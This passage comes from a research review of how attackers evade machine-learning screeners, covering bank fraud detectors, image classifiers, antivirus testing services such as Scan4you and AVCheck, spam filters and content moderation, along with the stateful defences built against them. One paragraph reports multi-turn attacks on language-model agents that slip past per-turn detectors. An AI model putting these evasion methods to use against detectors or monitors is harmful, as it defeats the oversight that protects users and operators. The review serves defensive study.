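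| Lunghi and colleagues | One real and two artificial datasets, each half fraud | No past data | An instant verdict on each of 4,000 payments | 28–97% on card data | Verdicts are instant and the detector never changes |

The ranges for the two Milan studies leave out attackers who had an exact copy of the detector.

#### Transfers rehearsed on a surrogate

The attacker in the 2020 study trains a surrogate model on old or leaked transfers and tests each planned fraud on it, without ever probing the bank. The attacker then sends only the transfers that pass. The attacker also controls the victim's account, perhaps through malware, and can choose the amount and time of each transfer.

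How well this worked depended mainly on the bank's detector. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, accepted 52% to 65% of the transfers, a poor rate for an attacker who needs a whole series to succeed. In one scenario, the attacker sent about 12 transfers per victim, and the random forest caught at least one of them in 93% of attacks. Across all scenarios, it did so in 66% to 95% of attacks. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, never caught more than 5% of attacks.

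The bank's own system, BankSealer, accepted 75% to 95% of the transfers. But it had caught only 11.5% of ordinary simulated frauds before anyone tried to evade it, so the attack probably explains little of this result. BankSealer's low detection rate was partly due to the researchers being unable to tune it as they had tuned the other systems. The abstract gives an overall evasion rate of 60% to 100%, but the lowest rate in the detailed results is 45%, for a detector that learns from analysts' feedback.

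Knowing which features the bank's detector used hardly helped the attacker. The neural network accepted 85% to 93% of transfers from an attacker with that knowledge, and 85% to 89% from one who knew nothing about the detector. An attacker with an exact copy got every transfer through, because the attacker could test each one on the copy first and get the same verdict the bank would give. Keeping the feature list secret may therefore protect a bank less than expected, while a leak of the finished model would do severe damage.

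#### Two months of retraining

Paladini and colleagues gave their simulated thief some real feedback. The thief picks 30 victims and tests each transfer on a surrogate model, which rejects about nine in ten. If the bank flags a transfer, it freezes the victim's account. If the bank accepts the transfer, it adds the transfer to its training data as legitimate, and the thief tries larger amounts after the next retraining.

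With limited knowledge, the thief stole between €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the detector and how greedy the strategy was. The bank eventually froze the accounts of 53% to 91% of the victims. The freeze often came too late to save much, since the median detected fraud came between three and 16 days into the attack.

The study presents this as poisoning, but it is hard to tell how much the poisoning contributed. The accepted frauds were only one or two in every 10,000 transactions. The thief's strategy also raised the amounts each round, so growing losses don't prove that retraining moved the decision boundary. An accepted fraud can help the thief without retraining, because it joins the victim's history and makes the next large transfer look more normal.

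The simulated losses are probably too high as well, because only the detector can protect a victim in the simulation. In reality, someone who loses several thousand euros over two months would usually call the bank.

At least half of the crafted transfers got through in almost every test, even though these detectors were strict. They wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, whereas Carminati and colleagues had assumed that a bank can inspect about 1% of all transfers. Flagging 5% of legitimate transfers would have produced about 8,500 false alarms over the two-month test period.

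As a defence, Paladini and colleagues trained the detectors on artificial frauds. They made these from real transfers by keeping the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate, and changing details that a thief can't easily copy, such as the connection. This stopped the attack completely in some tests, but it also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. With one detector, the defence occasionally increased the amount of money lost.

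#### Loan applications and a live system

Cartella and colleagues attacked a model that scores loan applications for risk. They treated rejected applications as frauds and tried to get 82 of them accepted. Standard attack software failed on all 82 because it stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model accepted only applications that scored 0.192 or less. After they corrected this, the software succeeded on all 82.

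At first, many of the altered applications contained impossible values, such as a fraction where the form needs a whole number. With one method, 87% of the new values were impossible. The researchers then ruled out impossible values, barred changes to fields such as age, and steered the attacks away from ten fields that a loan officer would probably check. All three methods still succeeded every time. One of them had changed about seven of those ten fields per application before the restrictions, and changed about three after.

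The final test used an undisclosed commercial system. The researchers prepared 44 altered frauds on a surrogate model and submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original, but accepted only six without human review. That is a success rate of 14%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Much of the gap between this result and the laboratory results is probably because the laboratory attackers could query the model after every change, but submitted only finished attempts to the live system. A 14% success rate could still be profitable for a fraudster who loses little when an attempt fails.

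#### Card payments without a stolen dataset

All three of these attacks need data that few card thieves have, but FRAUD-RLA starts without any. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Each action is a choice of the payment details that the thief controls, and the reward is an accepted payment. The thief can see some of the other details but not change them, and cannot see others, such as the card's history.

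Success rates varied widely with the type of model and the features the attacker controlled. On simulated card payments, when the attacker controlled every feature, a random forest accepted 15% of the first 300 payments, 37% of the first 1,000 and 75% of all 4,000. These rates are cumulative, and over the last 3,000 payments alone it accepted about 88%. When the attacker could not control features based on the histories of the card and the shop terminal, the random forest accepted only 28% of the 4,000, and the attack learned almost nothing. A neural network in the same setting accepted 80% of the first 300 and 97% overall.

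On real card payments from 2013, the neural network accepted at least 86% of the first 300 attack payments in every setting. The random forest accepted between 46% and 87%, with the lowest rate when half of the features were hidden and another quarter were fixed. The two models had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, so a detector's performance on ordinary fraud is a poor guide to how well it resists an attack. Random forests also held up better than neural networks in both Milan studies.

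The early refusals matter most to a thief. A success rate of 15% over the first 300 payments means 255 refusals, and in this model a refusal can block the card. Few thieves could keep going after losing so many cards before the attack starts to work. For the neural network in the harder setting, there are about 60 refusals in the same stage.

It is hard to say whether a real attack would do better or worse. The researchers trained and tested the detectors on data in which half of the payments were fraudulent. The published figures imply that the random forest for simulated payments wrongly flags about 4% of genuine ones. If 1,000 of a million payments were fraudulent, it would catch about 820 of them and raise 43,000 false alarms. A bank would have to make it more lenient, which would help the attacker. But late or misleading verdicts, limits on how often a card can be used and regular retraining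 would hinder the attacker. Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against a real system.

### Counting refusals as well as probes

Debenedetti and colleagues checked five well-known image attacks and found that the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. An attack that seems efficient because it needs only 2,000 queries may therefore be flagged 1,000 times.

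These attacks mainly use two kinds of query. The first tests whether a small random change crosses the boundary. The classifier flags about half of these queries, and the attacker can't reduce that share without already knowing where the boundary lies. The second measures the distance to the boundary in one direction. For this, the attacker can start on the accepted side, move toward the boundary in small steps, and stop at the first refusal, as in the one-account search described earlier.

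Climbing gives the attacker more information per flag. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit when both outcomes are equally likely, so an attacker whose queries are flagged half the time learns two bits per flag. A climb that finds the boundary to within one part in a thousand gives about ten bits for a single flag.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt four attacks around such climbs and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The increase in total queries depended on the attack. RayS, which limits the largest change to any one pixel, needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total to cut flagged queries by slightly more than half. Attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the two images needed 350 to 1,420 times as many in total.

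Avoiding flags can require far more queries, as in the rebuilt version of HopSkipJump, one of the straight-line attacks. The original typically made about 1,750 queries, of which the classifier flagged 950. The new version drew about 340 fewer flags but needed more than 1.1 million queries, which would take one account posting 2,400 times a day over 15 months to send. On these figures, the new version is better for the attacker only if a flag is more than about 3,300 times as damaging as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and X that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the new version may or may not be worthwhile.

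Attackers can sometimes set off fewer flags without making more unflagged queries. A version of RayS that searched in two stages and stopped early set off 1.8 times fewer flags than the original and made 8% fewer unflagged queries.

They also used RayS to attack a commercial filter for sexual images. The original version made 225 queries, and the filter flagged 172 of them. The rebuilt version made 311, and the filter flagged 79. That is 38% more queries, although another passage in the paper gives the increase as 21%. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Facebook does, an attacker using the rebuilt version would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are estimates, because the filter was a paid service that did not penalize users for violations.

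The commercial filter was also harder to fool than the laboratory models. Real image files store colours as whole numbers, so an attacker can't make the tiny adjustments that these methods rely on. The successful images had visible distortions, though a person could still see what they showed.

### Keeping a record of past queries

Probing in small steps produces hundreds of accepted submissions that are nearly identical. A filter that judges each one separately misses this pattern, but a defender who compares them can see it. Stateful detection means keeping a history of submissions and looking for series that resemble probing. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presented the first defence of this kind against attacks that alter images to fool a classifier.

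One detection system stores every query from an account as a list of 256 numbers. A neural network produces the list, and the researchers trained the network to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, even if one is rotated or brightened. When a new query arrives, the system finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the system flags the account, and the operator can close it.

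Chen and colleagues tested two standard attacks on small colour pictures. Both eventually got every picture misclassified, but one set off the detector 288 times per picture and the other 6,377 times. The detector caught each attack once every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate because it needs 50 stored queries for comparison. An attacker who loses an account at each detection would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one picture misclassified.

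They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary queries. That was low for the field, where 5% was not unusual, but they acknowledged that a real service may need a lower rate. If false alarms are independent, an honest user who submits 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of triggering at least one, and could lose their account. They also estimated the 0.1% rate from a random stream of unrelated pictures. A photographer who uploads 200 frames of the same wedding might look much more like an attacker.

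#### Attacks on the detector itself

Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own defence by disguising each query so that successive queries looked less alike. The best version succeeded on 76% of pictures but still set off 97 detections on average. Another attack, which relied partly on a surrogate, set off 82 but succeeded only 14% of the time.

They also considered a patient attacker who somehow knows which query will set off the detector and waits until the history has expired. If the system keeps queries for 100 hours, 97 such waits take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to replace them with new ones. At the prices of a commercial image service, this would raise the cost of altering one picture from about $20 to about $1,500. Storage would cost the operator at most 14 cents a month per user.

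An attacker also learns from a closed account that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could gain roughly 5.6 bits of information from each closed account, and suggested delaying closures to make them less informative. They thought an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn the detector's own boundary this way.

The defence has no effect on an attacker who prepares everything on a surrogate and submits only the result. Chen and colleagues therefore combined it with a classifier trained on altered pictures. This reduced the success rate of one such attack from 59% to 16% and of another from 74% to 14%. But the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, which many operators would find too high.

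The same design would be hard to use for card payments. An account can make 50 queries before the detector has enough history to flag anything, and a thief may use a stolen card only a few times. Similarity is also a weak signal when honest customers buy the same coffee every morning. A bank would have to connect attempts across many cards and find a better measure of their similarity.

#### From pairs of queries to groups

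Comparing every new query with all the stored ones becomes slow on a busy platform. *Blacklight*, which Huiying Li and colleagues released in 2020, reduces each picture to a small set of hashes, short codes computed from pieces of the image, and looks for earlier pictures that share many of its codes. A computer can look up a code almost as quickly in a huge store as in a small one, so the operator can keep one record for the whole platform, and attackers can't clear their history by opening a new account.

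Both systems need a limit on how similar two queries may be. Suppose that 1% of honest submissions fall within 5 units of an earlier one, and 4% fall within 7. A detector with a limit of 5 misses an attacker who moves 6 units at a time. Raising the limit to 7 catches the attacker but flags four times as many honest submissions. In 2023, Ashish Hooda and colleagues proved that a broad class of stateful defences faces this trade-off, and that any given rate of false positives caps the share of attacks they can detect. Such a defence may still be useful despite this cap, because larger steps make the attacker's search less precise.

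Other work from 2023 showed that attackers who adapt to these defences can severely weaken them. When a detector rejects a query for being too similar to previous ones, the rejection helps the attacker learn where the detector's limit lies. The earlier tests had therefore overstated the strength of stateful detection.

Query provenance analysis, a defence published in 2024, examines groups of queries by linking each query to the earlier ones it resembles and analysing the resulting pattern. An attacker may be able to make any two queries different enough to avoid detection, but a long search still tends to leave a chain in which each query is derived from the one before, and ordinary traffic seldom forms such chains.

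By 2026, researchers were testing the same idea on language-model agents, where an attacker can spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. Detectors that judged one turn at a time reached an F1 score of at most 0.26, while one that judged the whole sequence reached 0.76. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. If the two shares are equal, a detector that scores 0.76 misses about one attack in four, and about one in four of its alarms is false. On a service where attacks are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

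## Malware authors who test against antivirus software

Stateful detection works only on submissions that the defender receives, and malware authors can often test their work without sending the defender anything. Antivirus software screens files for malware on the customer's own computer, so an author can buy a copy, stop it from reporting to its maker, and scan a new file. If the program flags the file, the author changes it and scans it again.

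Malware authors can buy the antivirus software they want to evade, but fraudsters can't do the same because banks don't sell copies of their fraud detectors. At best, a fraudster can train a surrogate model and hope that it agrees with the original. In Carminati and colleagues' simulations, attacks planned with an exact copy of the detector never failed, and a malware author starts with something close to such a copy. A flagged probe also does a malware author no more harm than any other, because there is no account to lose.

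A malware author's tests don't perfectly predict whether antivirus software will catch a file on a victim's computer. Antivirus makers keep updating their products, so a file that passes today may fail next week. Many products also look up files or web addresses on the maker's servers. An author who allows these lookups during testing gives the maker information about the malware, while one who blocks them tests a weaker version of the product.

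### Public scanners keep what they receive

Malware authors can also test for free on public services such as VirusTotal, which scans an uploaded file with many antivirus products at once. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal first checks whether it has seen an identical file before. If not, it forwards the file to 71 outside security providers and stores the results in a database that others can search. Even a small edit makes a file new to VirusTotal, so each version an author tests there goes to the companies whose products it is meant to evade.

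Other public services run sandboxes, isolated computers that execute a file and record what it does. These services also keep their records, which let researchers look for malware authors among the users.

### Looking for developers in a sandbox's records

In *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched the records of Anubis, a public sandbox that received over 32 million submissions between 2006 and 2013. Most came in bulk from security companies, researchers and automatic collection systems. An author testing unfinished malware would probably upload it by hand, before anyone else had seen it, so the team kept only the submissions that fit this description.

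| What remained after each step | Files |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 32,294,094 |
| Sent by regular users | 6,660,022 |
| Not also part of a bulk upload | 522,699 |
| New to the antivirus company Symantec | 420,750 |
| New to VirusTotal | 214,321 |
| Working programs of the right type | 184,548 |
| Not packed | 121,856 |

Packing compresses or scrambles a program so that its code is hard to read. The researchers left out packed files because they wanted to check their results by reading the code. Malware authors often pack their programs, so this step probably removed many real cases.

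A single new file is weak evidence of development, since some malware rewrites its own code as it spreads. Graziano and colleagues therefore required at least two versions that showed an author's edits. They grouped very similar files that had arrived within a week of each other, which produced 5,972 groups averaging 4.5 files each. An expert labelled 157 groups by hand, and the researchers used these to train a classifier to recognise development. Some of the best clues were the time between creating a file and uploading it, small changes in file names, and programs that connected back to the network they had been uploaded from. In cross-validation, the classifier found 97.4% of the development groups and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others.

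It flagged 3,038 groups as probable development. Antivirus products on VirusTotal classed 1,474 of these as malicious, including 1,082 groups of trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as harmless ones. Many of the rest contained small programs that only collected information about the sandbox and sent it out. The people who wrote these were studying the sandbox so they could recognise it later, and weren't testing malware yet.

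The total is uncertain. The researchers checked 20 randomly chosen flagged groups and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, or some 400 groups. The total may also be slightly too high because 42% of the hand-labelled groups were malware development, while the classifier flagged 51% of all groups. Even with 400 errors, more than 2,600 cases would remain. The method could also find only authors who used one public sandbox and did not pack their files.

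In one case, an author uploaded three versions of a trojan within 15 minutes, each less than a minute after creating it. The first ran until the sandbox's time limit. The second added a check for the sandbox and shut down after five seconds, and the third only adjusted that check. This is the same kind of search used to find a fraud filter's limit, except that the feedback is a sandbox report.

Another author uploaded four versions of a program that no product on VirusTotal recognised, even months or years later. The author then hid the fourth version inside a different program, and 37 of 50 products flagged the combination. The finished malware also connected to the computer that the author had used to upload it, which could have helped investigators find its owner. The researchers saw similar connections in 1,817 other groups.

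### How much warning the uploads gave

Symantec later found 228 of the files from the malicious groups on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after their upload to Anubis. Defenders could have had that much of a head start by examining the uploads when they arrived. Victims didn't necessarily go unprotected for that long, because some of the time passed before the malware writers released their work. Graziano and colleagues estimated that a working system would raise two or three alerts a day, few enough for analysts to check by hand.

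They also looked for files from 12 well-known attack campaigns. In every campaign, someone had uploaded at least one file to Anubis before the attack became public. The median lead was 13 months. It was one month for Stuxnet, eight months for Red October and 44 months for Regin, a spying tool.

These longer lead times are not evidence that the developers were testing, because all of the files were already in circulation when they reached Anubis. Several came from large US universities, perhaps through automatic monitoring of their networks. Graziano and colleagues said they couldn't claim to have observed the campaigns' development. *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (2017) omits this caveat, though it reports the early uploads immediately after discussing developers' tests.

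It isn't clear that the files went undetected. The 2015 paper describes them that way, but Graziano later wrote on the blog of Cisco, which sells security products, that vendors usually detect such threats within hours and had simply failed to connect the files to the right campaigns. If so, Regin's importance went unrecognised for 44 months, but it may have evaded antivirus software for only part of that time.

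There seems to be little later research on how malware developers use public scanners. Graziano and colleagues cite two investigations from around the same time that found known hacking groups testing on VirusTotal, and the 2017 survey still lists detecting malware under development as an immature topic. Publishing the method may also have made it less useful, since Graziano and colleagues expected some malware authors to respond by switching to private checkers, which thousands of people were already using.

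### Paying for secrecy

A counter-antivirus service scans customers' files with many antivirus products and promises not to share the files with the products' makers. Scan4you, which opened in 2009, was the largest known service of this kind for years. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* lists its prices as $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for up to 100,000 scans, which is as little as 0.03 cents per scan. Lowd and Meek's hardest spam test took a median of 261,000 probes, and three months' subscription, at $90, would cover that many scans.

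VirusTotal offered scans for free, so Scan4you's customers were mostly paying for secrecy. If a malware author tests an undetected program on VirusTotal, antivirus companies get the final version and may recognise it before the first victim opens it. Private testing keeps the program from them until the attack begins, and a few extra days of undetected attacks could easily be worth more than the $30 fee.

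A malware author could get the same secrecy by buying every product and running them all in isolation. Trend Micro suggests that some services began this way, as internal tools of criminal groups. But keeping dozens of products installed and up to date is a lot of work for one author, and the cost per person is small if thousands share it. Scan4you wasn't especially profitable. Trend Micro estimates that it could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, the equivalent of 500 monthly subscriptions.

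Customers also had to believe the promise of secrecy, since they were giving unreleased malware to strangers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus* mentions a free competitor, NoDistribute, so that promise alone was not enough to justify a fee. Scan4you's operators had been active in cybercrime since at least 2006, which probably made them more credible to criminals than a newcomer.

The service also made testing easy to automate. The developer of Citadel, a widely used malware toolkit, connected Scan4you to the toolkit so that users could scan their files without visiting the website.

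### What the antivirus company no longer sees

Private testing deprives an antivirus company of early copies of a file and of information about how its author developed it. In the Anubis records, researchers could see the order of an author's edits, the time of each upload and the network it came from. A company that never receives the drafts can't compare them, so it has no history to use for stateful detection.

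Using a private scanner also shortens the Defense and Mutate phases of Stein and colleagues' cycle, when the attacker earns nothing. The attacker can rescan a released file to learn whether a product has begun to detect it, and can have a replacement ready before losing most of the income.

Scan4you was less private than it claimed. Trend Micro's *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted* explains that the operators had switched off the feedback Trend Micro products normally send about scanned files. But customers could also check whether security companies had blacklisted their web addresses, and those checks went to Trend Micro's servers. Customers usually ran them just before starting a campaign. From 2012 on, Trend Micro could see the checks, and in many cases it blocked a new malicious address before anyone had used it.

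### The Scan4you trial

Scan4you went offline in May 2017, after police in Latvia arrested its operators, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs. Latvia extradited both men to the United States. Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018, according to the Latvian broadcaster LSM's *Latvian national sentenced to 14 years in US prison over hacking*. Bondars went to trial that May. The jury convicted him on three counts, including conspiracy to violate the US computer crime law, after a five-day trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*.

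The evidence showed that one customer used Scan4you to test malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. The evidence also connected the service to Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Prosecutors showed that Scan4you had at least thousands of users and had promised them anonymity.

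The judge sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison and found a total loss of $20.5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* doesn't break this figure down, and the two losses it itemises add up to only about $792 million. The difference probably comes from US sentencing guidelines, which count at least $500 for each stolen card number. At that rate, 40 million numbers would come to $20 billion, and Citadel's losses would account for the remaining $500 million. If the court calculated the figure this way, it is a poor estimate of the money victims lost.

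### AVCheck

By 2025, AVCheck was one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. On 27 May that year, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took it offline as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware services. They seized four domains and the server behind them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the domains belonged to AVCheck, Crypt.guru and two sites under the name Cryptor.

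Two services linked to AVCheck, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, sold crypting, which disguises malware so that antivirus products are less likely to recognise it. Even a customer with little skill could work by trial and error, using AVCheck to learn whether a version passed and a crypting service to produce the next one.

Undercover investigators bought services from the seized sites to confirm what the services were for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* adds that, according to court documents, email addresses and other data connected the sites to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

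Dutch police also set up a fake login page to confront AVCheck's users and warn them off. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the investigation had by then produced evidence about the service's users as well as its administrators. The page may also have deterred people who never saw it. Customers can't verify what a testing service does with the files they upload, and a service that the police might be running is worse for them than a public scanner.

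In January 2026, Dutch authorities arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that he had left the Netherlands for the United Arab Emirates. Data from the seized servers had led investigators to him and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped run the platform, according to Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network*.

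### Where the customers went

It is unclear what replaced AVCheck. The market for malware was still active in 2026. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that police targeted three malware networks in June, including StealC. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation less than five months later that again included StealC among its targets. People who sell and use such malware still have a reason to test it, but neither operation reveals where they do so.

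When Scan4you closed, Trend Micro expected the service's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online. Trend Micro could observe the address checks that both services made, and it saw no significant growth at VirusCheckMate after May 2017. It concluded that most of Scan4you's customers had stopped using public counter-antivirus services.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. Trend Micro could see address checks but not file scans, so it would have missed customers who used VirusCheckMate only for files. It would also have missed customers who moved to a service that hid its checks better, or who began running antivirus products themselves. Address checks are also a rough measure of demand. The number Trend Micro recorded from Scan4you fell by almost 90% between October 2013 and June 2016, well before the arrests, and then rose above its earlier level by May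 2017.

### How much does testing help an attack?

The obvious replacement for Scan4you didn't grow after Scan4you closed. The Dutch police call a good counter-antivirus service essential for malware attacks, but if it were, Scan4you's customers would have needed a new one almost immediately. Either they found less visible ways to test, or many of them could manage without testing. The available evidence doesn't show which, and the answer matters for judging how much police achieve by closing a service.

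The court record doesn't show how much testing on Scan4you helped criminals. It establishes that they tested malware there and that the malware did great damage, but some of that damage would have happened without the tests. Measuring the effect of testing would require comparing the results of similar malware that authors had and hadn't tested. Customers kept paying for years, which is some evidence that the service was valuable, but it shows only that they expected to gain more than the price of about $30 a month. Malware that passes a scan can still fail, because many security products watch what a program does after it starts, and a company may block the web address the program depends on.

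It is just as hard to tell how many tested programs escape detection altogether. If the 1,474 malicious groups from Anubis were of average size, they contained about 6,600 files, of which Symantec later found 228 on customers' computers. The others include unfinished drafts that nobody released and malware that infected only computers outside Symantec's sample. Some may never have been detected by any antivirus product, but in these records they look the same as the abandoned drafts.

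## Spam, phishing and content moderation

Unlike malware authors, spammers can't buy a copy of the filter they want to evade, so they have to probe the live service, where the operator can watch them. Platforms have therefore seen a lot of probing, but they choose how much of it to describe and can't describe attacks they didn't notice.

### Facebook's record from 2011

By March 2011, Facebook's defences were making 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second, according to Stein and colleagues. About a fifth of the checks, or five billion a day, covered actions such as posting or sending a message. A filter that wrongly stopped 0.1% of those would have interrupted people five million times a day.

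Stein and colleagues also published the timeline of one phishing campaign. The attacker began by sending links to a fake login page from a few hijacked accounts. Anyone who entered a password there gave the attacker another account to send from, and within a couple of hours the campaign was growing exponentially. Facebook's system detected the campaign in the eighth hour and immediately began blocking it. The number of messages then fell as Facebook returned the accounts to their owners. Until the eighth hour, the attacker had little reason to probe because the original message was still getting through.

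The table shows how other attackers had to change their methods in response to five defences. The last row comes from a Facebook engineer's review of 2011, and the others come from Stein and colleagues.

| What Facebook did | How attackers responded |
|---|---|
| Filtered bulk messages with predictable subject lines | Broke up the text with punctuation, code and images, and spread the messages across more channels |
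| Added users' spam reports, senders' internet addresses and signs of disguised text to the filter | Had to send through hijacked computers and proxies |
| Compared the locations of successive logins | Logged in through hijacked computers and proxies |
| Set CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs | Used malware called Koobface, which got its victims to solve the puzzles |
| Blocked scams that trick people into pasting harmful code into their browsers | Tricked people into installing harmful browser extensions |

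Only the first response involved rewording a message, the tactic closest to laboratory attacks. In the others, attackers changed where they connected from, who solved the puzzle or how they reached their victims. They probably began with the wording because it was the cheapest thing to change. Stein said in *Protecting the Graph* (2011), a talk about the same system, that web domains are cheap and "text is cheaper". The talk also describes Koobface, which stayed active for two and a half years, as extremely adaptive.

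The Facebook engineer found that attackers often reacted quickly to a new defence, sometimes within hours. One campaign used fake accounts to promote a website for Russian brides. Facebook was already shutting down many such accounts before they could send a friend request, so these accounts sent none and instead commented on public threads and waited for other people to befriend them. Attackers had also learned when the engineers were away, and usually struck on Friday nights.

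Stein and colleagues saw attackers protect hijacked accounts much more carefully than fake ones. A hijacked account has real friends who trust it, while a fake one has no history and is easy to replace. One would expect this extra care if attackers lose far more by being flagged than by making an ordinary probe.

### Attacks on Gmail and on user reports

Bursztein describes similar behaviour at Google, where adversaries constantly probe the classifiers and are especially quick to try out new products. One spammer discovered that Gmail displayed only part of certain messages, and put the names of reputable websites in the hidden part to try to mislead the filter. Services can slow this kind of testing by limiting how often one account or internet address can post. Bursztein believes these limits are a major reason for the busy black markets in accounts and addresses.

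Some groups try to poison the filter's training data instead. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked.

Attackers also turn reports and ratings against other people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores. Sellers on black markets discussed how to use Google's systems to get rid of a competitor. Other attackers bought fake likes for innocent people's posts, either to get those people punished or to hide the real customers. Such an attacker only needs to know that the screener takes reports or ratings into account, not where its boundary lies.

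Platforms can't ignore user reports. Stein and colleagues found them the most effective defence against malware that spreads through a victim's own computer, because the sender's address looks normal. Facebook therefore gave more weight to reports from people with a good record of reporting and limited how many reports each person could make.

These accounts are old, and platforms seem to have published little as detailed since. They also come from employees describing their own defences, so they are better evidence of what attackers tried than of how often the attempts worked.

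### Altered hashtags

Researchers outside the platforms can study moderation more easily than spam filtering, because many of the posts are public. Instagram responded to communities that promote eating disorders by blocking searches for some hashtags and putting warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags, and that these spellings became more complex over time. The groups that used them showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders.

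Anyone can do this kind of probing with little effort by searching for a hashtag to see whether it returns results, and a failed search doesn't put an account at risk.

According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community. The researchers suggested keeping the tags searchable but first showing links to organisations that offer help.

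The data can't establish the claim in the university's full headline that banning words makes the problem worse. Nobody knows how the same communities would have developed without the restrictions. The most committed members may have been the most likely to follow the new spellings, which would make the groups using them look more extreme even if no individual had changed. The posts also don't show how many people never found the community because the obvious search terms had stopped working.

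A follow-up suggests that avoiding the filter was only part of the reason for the new spellings. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined over two million posts and found that altered spellings became more common and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme versions. Someone who only wanted to avoid a block would have no reason to change a spelling more than necessary. An unusual spelling can also show that the writer belongs to the group, and Stewart and colleagues point out that communities often use language to signal membership.

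### Ordinary users who learn the limits

Many people who break no rules now alter their words too. *Algospeak* is the popular name for words people change or invent so that moderation software won't recognise them. In 2023, Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug published interviews with 19 TikTok creators about using it. The creators wanted to avoid removals they saw as unjustified while making sure their audience could still find the videos. One common substitution replaces "lesbian", a word that breaks no rule.

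These creators are trying to avoid being wrongly flagged, whereas an adversary wants the screener to accept something it should reject. But their behaviour can look the same to a platform, because both may post several versions of the same thing, change a word after each removal and tell others what worked. A defence that looks only for this pattern would catch creators as well as adversaries.

Intentions can also vary within one community. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing and interviewing people with eating disorders. They found that moderation pressured them to conform and also led them to resist. Counting altered hashtags can't distinguish people looking for support from people promoting starvation.

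Text can change without anyone trying to avoid a filter. Stein and colleagues describe chain letters that grew to 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes. The wording changed as people passed the letters on, but software that looks for approximate matches worked well against them, mainly because nobody was trying to defeat it.

There seems to be no good estimate of how often users are right about what triggers moderation. Interviews record what people believe, but checking those beliefs usually takes data that only the platform has.

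Creators who guess at moderation rules from how their videos perform will probably make many mistakes. Suppose that one in five of a creator's videos does badly for reasons unrelated to moderation. If the creator has 50 favourite words and uses each in two videos, both videos will do badly for about two of the words by chance. The creator may conclude that the platform suppresses those words and replace them. The next video has an 80% chance of doing well whichever words it uses, and if it does, the theory will seem to be confirmed.

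A spammer with hundreds of accounts can collect enough results to avoid this mistake. In Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulations, a secret rule similarly did the most harm to applicants who had seen only a few results.

### Whether real attackers use laboratory methods

The attackers in these records have so far relied mostly on experience and guesswork. Laboratory attacks are more systematic, and many use gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in each feature would move a model's score, so the attacker can use it to find the most efficient changes. Computing it exactly requires access to the model, but an attacker can also use a surrogate model or estimate the gradient from many queries.

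In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that anyone does this outside the laboratory. They found no such attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check.

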